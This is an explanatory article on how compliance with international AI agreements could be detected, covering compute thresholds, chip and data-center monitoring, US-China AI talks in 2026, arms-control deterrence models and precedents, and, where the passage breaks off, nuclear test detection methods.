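# Technical detectability as a precondition for international AI agreements

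## What an AI agreement would need to detect

Technical detectability, in arms control and in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which one state can find out whether another is doing something that an agreement between them limits. It depends partly on what the activity consumes, emits and leaves behind, and partly on access, since inspectors can learn more inside a building than from satellite images of it. Detectability matters because states rarely accept limits that they think a rival could secretly break. During the Cold War, what seismologists could detect influenced which nuclear tests states agreed to ban. An agreement on AI would raise the same problem. AI consists largely of software, which is far easier to copy and move than a warhead, although the hardware it runs on is much harder to hide than the software.

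### Compute, chips and data centers

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numerical settings. Developers arrive at those settings through training, in which they feed data to the model, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the settings slightly, and repeat the process a vast number of times. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that performs the arithmetic. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

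Ordinary processors are too slow for this work, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many operations in parallel. Analysts usually compare chips with the H100, which the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and often express a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same processing power. For a large training run, developers connect thousands of chips through fast networks to work on one model. The connected chips are called a cluster, and the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling, is a data center.

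The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, names compute as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it. Large clusters are conspicuous, and outsiders can count chips and measure their speed. A government can also withhold chips in a way it cannot withhold data or algorithms. Production is concentrated too, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

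Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. The Board says a stand-in is necessary because present techniques for examining the inside of a model cannot reliably establish its properties to another party, and even developers struggle to establish many of them. A rival could therefore hardly check the claims behind a rule about dangerous capabilities, but could check those behind a rule about compute at least in part. However, a compute rule matches the danger only loosely, and the match gets worse as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

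Arms controllers distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence about what another party does, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether the party keeps the agreement. The evidence might be a satellite picture, an electricity record or an inspector's count of chips. If a satellite picture shows a new data center, for example, judging whether its owner should have declared it depends as much on the wording of the treaty as on the picture. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets two standards: warning should come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and a violation should be very likely to come to light.

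### A running example: declaring every run above 10^26 FLOP

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Before starting such a run, each state must tell the other where it will take place, how many chips it will use and roughly how long it will last. The agreement would not limit training itself, so it is about the mildest rule that would still need verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement, in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute check for that notice before they grant access.

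The figure of 10^26 FLOP is an example of a compute threshold, an agreed amount of computation above which a training run falls under a rule. In 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful systems had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and at that pace a tenfold rise takes about 20 months. If the trend held, a threshold that only an exceptional project would have crossed in 2024 would cover leading developers' ordinary flagship models by late 2026.

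To see what an outsider could observe, one has to convert the threshold into chips and electricity. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, on the 16-bit numbers common in training. In a large cluster the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a reasonable assumption is that developers obtain 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The rest is division:

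- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
- Over 100 days, that means about 29,000 chips.
- At about 1.4 kW per chip, the cluster draws about 40 MW.

The chip uses about half of the 1.4 kW, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling accounts for the rest. The cluster would draw 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes, continuously for more than three months.

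Newer chips shrink all of these figures. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100 and now in wide use, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on the same kind of numbers. Assuming again 40% utilization, and about 2 kW per chip with everything around it, the same run takes 1.3 million chip-days. The duration matters even more than the model of chip:

| Length of the run | H100s needed | Power with H100s | B200s needed | Power with B200s |
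|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW | 43,000 | 86 MW |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 11 MW | 3,500 | 7 MW |

The threshold sets only the product of the number of chips and how long they run. A developer in a hurry needs a very large installation, but one willing to wait a year could draw less power than many ordinary commercial data centers. A developer that waits, however, risks falling behind its rivals.

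The size of the cluster also depends on utilization and numerical precision. The 100-day run needs about 39,000 H100s and 54 MW at 30% utilization, but about 23,000 H100s and 32 MW at 50%. Many chips also work about twice as fast on less precise, 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve the cluster. A treaty would therefore have to define which operations count toward the total.

An observer who estimates training compute from electricity use faces the same uncertainty. A steady draw of 40 MW for 100 days could mean 10^26 FLOP of training on H100s, almost 1.6 × 10^26 on B200s, or no training at all if the chips were running models for customers. Wasil and colleagues also expect estimates from energy use to be coarse, and perhaps good enough to detect only large violations.

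### Three families of methods

Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods of detection and sort them by whose cooperation each one requires.

**National technical means** require little or no cooperation from the state under suspicion. In arms control the term usually refers to satellites and other remote sensors. Wasil and colleagues extend it to energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. In the running example, an intelligence service would look for a building with cooling for tens of megawatts, imports of tens of thousands of chips and the payments behind them. These methods are available now, and governments have long experience with them in other fields. They are best at revealing that a large facility exists and reveal much less about the software running inside it. A state that made a serious effort at concealment, for instance by spreading its chips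 over several smaller sites, would weaken them further.

**Access-dependent methods** require the consent of the state that hosts the inspectors. They include visits to data centers, chip factories and AI developers' offices. Inspectors at a data center could compare the identifiers on the chips with a declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and read activity logs, if the chips keep them. There are good precedents for such inspections. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections at short notice when one party suspects another of a violation. The obstacle is that AI data centers hold commercial and military secrets. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors can establish that no unauthorized run is under way without learning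 exactly what the chips are working on. It is uncertain whether two rivals could agree on how much access to allow.

**Hardware-dependent methods** rely on rules built into the chips. The two methods are location tracking and automatic reporting, in which a chip's built-in software sends a notice when someone uses the chip outside agreed limits, for example by linking too many chips together. Nvidia has sold graphics cards with a comparable feature for a commercial purpose. The cards could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A treaty would require far more, because the adversary would be a government with physical possession of the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about whether such mechanisms could work between states. The most optimistic estimate is that they would take two years and tens of millions of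 dollars, while the most pessimistic view is that they are impossible. Millions of chips already in use have no such mechanism.

The methods that a state can use today without anyone's permission reveal the least about computation. Those that could reveal more either need a rival's consent or do not yet exist in a form that a rival would trust. Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods used together can cover one another's gaps. That is plausible, but they give examples of how each method might fail without measuring how often a combination would succeed.

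### Checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones

A state could break the 10^26 rule at a data center that the other side already knows about. It might report a run as smaller than it was, or describe training as inference. The other side would know the data center's location, its size and perhaps its number of chips, but not what those chips had computed. Satellites are little help in determining that. According to Wasil and colleagues, even inspectors on site could probably not detect an unauthorized run unless the chips kept logs of their activity.

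Alternatively, the state could train the model at an unreported site, which would first have to be found. Inspectors with complete access to twenty declared data centers learn nothing directly about a twenty-first, so the search depends on national technical means and insiders. Finding the site would not by itself prove a violation, because the current rule allows an undeclared 40 MW data center that only runs finished models. A rule about training runs therefore works better alongside a duty to declare large clusters, which would make any unreported large cluster a breach regardless of what it was computing.

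Chip accounting connects the two tasks. If the parties knew how many AI chips each of them owned, and inspectors could account for most of those at declared sites, the number left over would limit the size of any covert project. A party with 29,000 unaccounted-for H100s could complete a 10^26 run in 100 days, but with only 500 the run would take too long to be useful. The accounting would also have to cover chips in third countries, because a developer can rent them there, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions.

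### Where US-China talks stand in December 2026

The running example goes well beyond anything the United States and China have agreed. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former US officials told Chow in July that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would make the dialogue a modest form of monitoring. In the same month, leading AI developers asked for tools to pace development.

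The talks produced their first concrete result in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, though chip export controls were not up for negotiation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,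 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout is vaguer (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). In it, Xi urged both countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement.

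None of this requires the kind of detection a compute threshold would. An alert channel works only if a government chooses to report its own trouble, and a promise to keep humans in command concerns procedures that no satellite or power meter can observe. There is also little sign that Washington wants binding rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump declared US opposition to global regulation that could constrain AI. China says it wants to continue the bilateral dialogue but regards the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

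The US and China still disagree over chips, the one part of AI that outsiders can count. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides left Shenzhen without settling their differences over AI chips and export controls. That same week, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to be high on the agenda.

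## From the chance of detection to the willingness to sign

The usual argument that detectability is a precondition for agreement rests on the incentive to cheat. A state gains by secretly breaking a rule that others follow. Each state knows this about its rivals, so states sign only the limits they can check. If that is right, no treaty will cover an AI activity that outsiders cannot observe.

### How well the argument holds

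States do not always benefit from cheating in secret, because some weapons are worth so little that a state loses nothing by giving them up. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre conclude from historical cases that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of no special military value. The bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, for example, have no formal inspections, although they require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that states comply mainly because they fear retaliation in kind. This fear works best for rules about using weapons in war, since the victim of a gas attack knows about it at once. Outsiders would not notice a secret training run as readily, so fear of retaliation would deter it less.

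States do not always expect the worst of each other. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that formal agreements become more likely when governments are unsure of a rival's intentions, such as after a change of leadership. Governments that are confident of each other's restraint do not need a treaty, and those that are certain of being cheated will not sign one. When they are unsure, adversaries may risk an agreement, but only with strong monitoring. Even proven cheating need not end cooperation. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out that the United States negotiated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were still unresolved.

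The weakest step in the argument is the inference that governments, because they fear cheating, will sign only agreements they can check. They have signed at least one major ban, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, without a reliable way to check compliance.

### How likely detection has to be

A simple calculation shows how much detection it takes to deter a violation. Let G be what a state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability of detection, with gains and losses measured against keeping the agreement. Cheating does not pay when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

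pL > (1 − p)G

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > G, and therefore:

p > G / (G + L)

The chance of detection must exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 95% if the gain is 19 times the loss. If the loss is nine times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough.

The required probability therefore depends on the response to a violation as much as on the sensors. Responses have often been slow. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and according to Egel and Vaynman the two sides did not settle the matter until 1989. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If a violator expects no penalty, L is zero and no probability of detection will deter it. Proposals for AI agreements have paid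 less attention to responses than to detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what should follow a detected violation.

A violator can also choose how to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats the overall chance of detection as roughly that of the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs at declared data centers but only 40% of those at undeclared ones, the overall chance of detection is about 40%.

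Inspectors can, however, check a random sample of sites instead of visiting every one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses random sampling to look for nuclear warheads in orbit, and notes that safeguards on civilian nuclear material also rely on it. If inspectors check a random tenth of all sites and recognize every violation they see, a state that cheats at one site has a 10% chance of being caught, and a state that cheats at ten sites has a chance of about 65%. Sampling therefore works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single large project, which is the more likely form of a secret training run.

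The timing of visits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on an early arms control model in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party keeps count of the visits. Once they run out, the inspected party can cheat safely, so the inspector has to time visits unpredictably and keep some in reserve.

No government can measure G or L precisely, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for setting a standard. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that "adequate" verification is ultimately a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate, as it was in the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s.

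### Detection in time

Detection deters only if it comes before the violator has secured its gain. So p is, strictly, the probability of detecting a violation while the other side can still respond. The great powers of the 1920s had plenty of time, because a battleship took years to build. In the running example, the 10^26 FLOP training run takes 100 days on about 29,000 H100s, and the developer can copy the finished model within hours. Daley points out that finding the run after that still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

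Suppose an intelligence service has a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret run. The chance of discovery is then about 29% over 100 days and 72% over a year. Other things being equal, a fast run is therefore safer for the violator, but it needs a cluster almost four times as large, which should be easier to spot.

The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute. With less time to respond, deterring cheating takes more monitoring,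 which costs more. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the pause isn't worth its cost even at the start.

These dates follow from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but the mechanism applies more generally. If a pause lets chips accumulate, monitoring that was good enough in the first year may not be good enough in the third. Faster detection would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that near-real-time checks would make an agreement more stable, because a defector could not gain a large lead before the others reacted. This argument assumes chips with verification mechanisms that rivals would trust, and such chips do not yet exist.

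### False alarms

A monitoring system can also flag a state that has done nothing wrong. When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an intelligence service screens 1,000 data centers, ten of which hide an undeclared training run. It flags 90% of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It then has nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. If the service cut its false alarm rate to 0.5%, that share would rise to about 65%.

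False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. If f is the chance that a compliant state is wrongly punished, the condition becomes:

p > (G + fL) / (G + L)

With G equal to L, a false alarm rate of 20% raises the required chance of detection from 50% to 60%.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they will then miss more violations, and a host can exploit this. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines whether inspectors could monitor submarine reactors by detecting the antineutrinos they emit. If the inspectors kept false alarms below 5%, the host could choose an arrangement that forced them to set a high threshold for raising the alarm, which would lower their chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material.

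The usual remedy is to investigate an alarm further before punishing anyone. In the data center example, making accusations over all 59 alarms could wreck the agreement, but that many follow-up visits would be manageable. But the host would have to let inspectors in for these visits.

### When proof of compliance exposes other secrets

States could often overcome the fear of undetected cheating by opening their territory to inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes military secrets. Some deals that would benefit both sides therefore fail.

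In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state monitors another that could arm in secret. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information, in a war or an arms race, than keep the deal. Suppose deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance. No level of monitoring then satisfies both states. If satellites alone provided a 70% chance, the problem would disappear, because the monitored state would not have to admit anyone.

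When no secrets are at stake, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. This result assumes that enough access would eventually make detection certain. That assumption is reasonable for battleships and missile factories but less obviously true of software, which inspectors might fail to recognize even with unlimited access.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases:

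- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. It was a false alarm, and it contributed to the 2003 war.
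- **The great powers between the world wars.** The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down.
- **The United States and the Soviet Union.** Most of their agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor alone. The INF Treaty was an exception. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

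The cases are well chosen because they include both successes and failures, and the documents often show officials weighing this trade-off. They are weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Coe and Vaynman note that the three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries, which shows that the cases were large but not how many failed agreements the trade-off explains.

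### Telling military from civilian uses

AI chips have civilian and military uses, as do aircraft, reactors and satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two features of such a technology affect the chances of controlling it. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The other is how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

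Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Examples | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles | Agreements checked by intelligence services or restricted inspections |
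| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements of narrow scope or with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

Long-range rockets show that an object can be detected without being identified. By 1962, US satellites had located the main Soviet space launch facilities. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles, so Washington wanted inspections to tell the two apart, and talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964. Several years later, the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets still flew from large open launch pads. The superpowers could then agree on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this change mainly to better satellites. The two explanations are compatible but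 have different implications for AI, because sharper images of a data center will not help much if permitted and prohibited work look identical from above.

From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the US space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, but the United States refused. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

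Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the technologies in the bottom row, and suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this forecast to compute. First, their data leave out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, so the forecast extends the theory beyond the cases that support it. Second, they are concerned with telling military AI from civilian AI, which would be unnecessary under a rule that covers every run above 10^26 FLOP. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A duty to declare large runs would do far less economic damage.

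Access remains a problem. Daley places AI computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because a large cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and the military.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), non-aligned countries pressed for strict verification during the negotiations, but the final text contains only a duty to consult and a procedure for complaints to the UN Security Council. Cross (2021) explains that US officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site checks. The United States still signed the convention, which required it to give up little more because it had already renounced biological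 weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union secretly continued its program, much of it under an organization called Biopreparat. The decisions came from the top of the Communist Party and the military General Staff, according to the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (CSWMD) at the US National Defense University. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow in May 1990. According to a slide presentation from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM (2019)), Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat official, delivered Moscow's written denial and later called it "a lie from beginning to end". President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, not the convention, had exposed it. States then spent about a decade negotiating a verification system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, according to the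 Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The convention is a clear counterexample to the claim that states sign only agreements they can check. It also shows the danger of signing one they can't check, since it did not restrain a government determined to break it. It is uncertain whether inspections would have made the difference. Iraq hid most of its biological program from UN inspectors for several years in the 1990s, and Coe and Vaynman credit its discovery to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

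### How intrusive verification has been

Treaties vary widely in how much verification they provide for. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the verification measures in their texts. The number of measures and the depth of access count most. The score also reflects whether inspections are automatic, how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, who carries them out and what provisions the treaty contains on satellites and other national technical means.

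| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues found that political conditions explained these exceptions better than the weapons' danger did. The most intrusive treaties were mostly between two superpowers with similar capabilities and equally strong reasons to demand checks from each other.

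The scores come from a two-day research event, and the team chose the weights itself. The scores also measure what negotiators wrote down rather than what states could detect. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s would presumably score very low, although battleships were easy to see. The data include only agreements that states concluded, so they cannot show how many others failed for lack of verification.

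Thorough verification does not make an agreement last. None of the four highest-scoring agreements is still fully in operation. START I expired on schedule, the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, and New START ended without a replacement in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force. New START also continued for a time after its inspections stopped. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control* reports that when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, both governments promised to stay within the limits. The two governments could still watch each other's missiles by satellite.

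### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

Detectability alone is not enough for an agreement. Iraq could have proved that it had disarmed but considered the necessary inspections too dangerous. States also need a reason to want the agreement, and a violator has to expect a response that harms it.

Detectability is not necessary for getting signatures either. States will sign an agreement they cannot check if they want little of what it forbids, or if they think they could tolerate a rival's cheating. Detectability becomes close to necessary when cheating would bring a large advantage and the fear of being caught is the main thing preventing it. Even then, detection can be far from certain, provided that it comes early and the penalty is serious.

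AI agreements differ widely in this respect. The 10^26 FLOP rule requires only a declaration, so a cheater gains only secrecy. A moderate chance of detection might be enough, although the penalty for failing to declare a run would probably be mild as well. Breaking a pause in frontier development could bring a decisive lead, so the required probability of detection might approach the 95% in the earlier example. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that good verification could catalyze agreements, but acknowledges that they would still need substantial political will. That seems right, since better detection cannot create a shared interest in restraint but increases the number of limits that governments with such an interest could safely accept.

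## How nuclear tests are detected

A nuclear explosion releases a huge amount of energy and radioactive material in a fraction of a second. Some of this travels outward as light, sound, ground motion or airborne debris, and can reach instruments thousands of kilometers away. How much reaches them depends on where the explosion takes place. A test in the open air is very hard to hide, while a small one deep underground may escape notice.

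Some states watch for these signals with their own instruments. The US system is more sensitive than the international one, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US National Research Council review. But much of its data is secret, which makes it hard for the United States to use as proof to other governments.

The international network, called the International Monitoring System, was set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the network and shares the data with member states.

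| Type of facility | Planned number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Ground motion, reported continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Ground motion, reported on request |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, xenon gas |
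| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Samples from the stations |

In February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities (91%) had passed certification, according to the CTBTO (2026). Only three stations had done so by October 2000. The CTBTO detects and locates events, but the treaty leaves it to member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

### Explosions in the air and under water

An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive atoms that the wind can carry around the world. Radionuclide stations draw air through filters and measure the radiation from what collects there. The National Research Council estimates that the complete network would have, on average, about a 97% chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) within 14 days. Analysts use the proportions of different isotopes to distinguish a bomb from a reactor accident and to estimate when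 the explosion happened. They then run weather models backward to find where the debris came from.

Satellites are faster and more precise. A nuclear fireball brightens twice because the shock wave briefly blocks its light, and optical sensors detect this double flash. The United States first put nuclear explosion detectors on its Vela satellites in the early 1960s and now has them on GPS satellites. Other sensors detect the electromagnetic pulse, or the radiation from an explosion in space. The international network has no satellites, so this evidence comes only from states' national technical means.

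Infrasound stations record sound too low for human hearing. With 42 of the 60 stations working, the network could detect a 1-kiloton explosion across 80% of the Earth's surface. However, the early software produced so many false alarms that the data center in Vienna sometimes had to shut it down.

Sound travels even better under water, where a deep layer of the ocean traps it and carries it long distances, so 11 stations are enough. Six use underwater microphones (hydrophones), and five use seismometers on islands. Together with the seismic network, they can detect explosions of 10 tons or less in any ocean, and of less than 1 ton in most of them. An underwater explosion also produces a recognizable repeating pulse as its gas bubble expands and contracts. Hydrophones cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but large chemical explosions at sea are rare, and a nuclear one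 would release a lot of radioactivity.

### Picking up an underground test

Every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground. Rock blocks the flash and holds back most of the debris, so seismic waves are the main evidence. The fastest are P-waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel. S-waves shake the ground from side to side and travel at about 60% of the speed of P-waves. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves spread along the ground.

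The first step in detecting a nuclear test is to separate its signal from background noise and other sources of ground shaking. Each unit of seismic magnitude corresponds to a tenfold change in the size of the waves. According to the National Research Council, about 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4, and about ten times as many exceed magnitude 3. Detecting smaller tests therefore requires sorting through many more earthquakes.

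Analysts match signals that reached different stations from the same event, then calculate the place, depth and time that best explain the arrival times. By convention, the network's detection threshold is the magnitude at which an event has a 90% chance of being recorded by at least three stations, enough to locate it.

P-waves lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km, so a state can monitor a large country from outside its borders. Stations within 1,600 km pick up much smaller events, but the waves reaching them pass through the complicated geology of the crust, so seismologists have to calibrate these regional stations with events whose locations they already know. This has improved sensitivity up to tenfold in many continental areas.

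### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The second step is identification, which often starts with depth. An event that clearly took place more than 10 km down is unlikely to be an explosion, because nobody digs that deep. Seismologists can estimate depth from the delay between the direct P-wave and its echo off the surface. Depth rules out many earthquakes as possible tests, but not shallow ones.

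A second method compares body waves with surface waves. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions and produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more S-waves and surface waves. An explosion therefore has a lower surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. Atrisco, a US nuclear test in 1982, had a body-wave magnitude of 5.7 but a surface-wave magnitude of 4.2.

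This comparison is less reliable for small events, whose surface waves disappear into the noise. It nearly misidentified North Korea's first two tests as earthquakes under the CTBTO's screening rules, which the organization changed in 2010. The opposite mistake is also possible, because some shallow earthquakes look very much like explosions (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025, *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*).

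Regional stations allow a third test, the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at frequencies above about 2 cycles per second. In *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, Walter, Dodge and colleagues found that this ratio, measured at a station in northeast China, clearly separated all six North Korean tests from the region's earthquakes. They caution that nobody fully understands how explosions generate S-waves, and that the method has worked poorly on some deeply buried Soviet tests. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* adds that the method's performance is less certain for small events close to the station.

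Mine blasts can also be mistaken for nuclear tests, because seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Industry uses millions of tons of chemical explosives a year, and in the early 1990s some experts feared that mine blasts would overwhelm the monitoring system. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than the quantity of explosives suggested. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence to break up rock, which typically lowers the seismic magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units.

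Radioactive xenon can confirm that an underground explosion was nuclear. Xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in the rock when other products of the explosion stay trapped. The National Research Council concludes that at least half of underground tests of about 1 kiloton or more may release enough xenon for distant stations to detect. Reactors that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, which causes a few suspicious readings every year.

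### From magnitude to yield

The third step is to estimate the yield, the energy of the explosion. For tests in hard rock at the former Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the usual formula is:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10 Y

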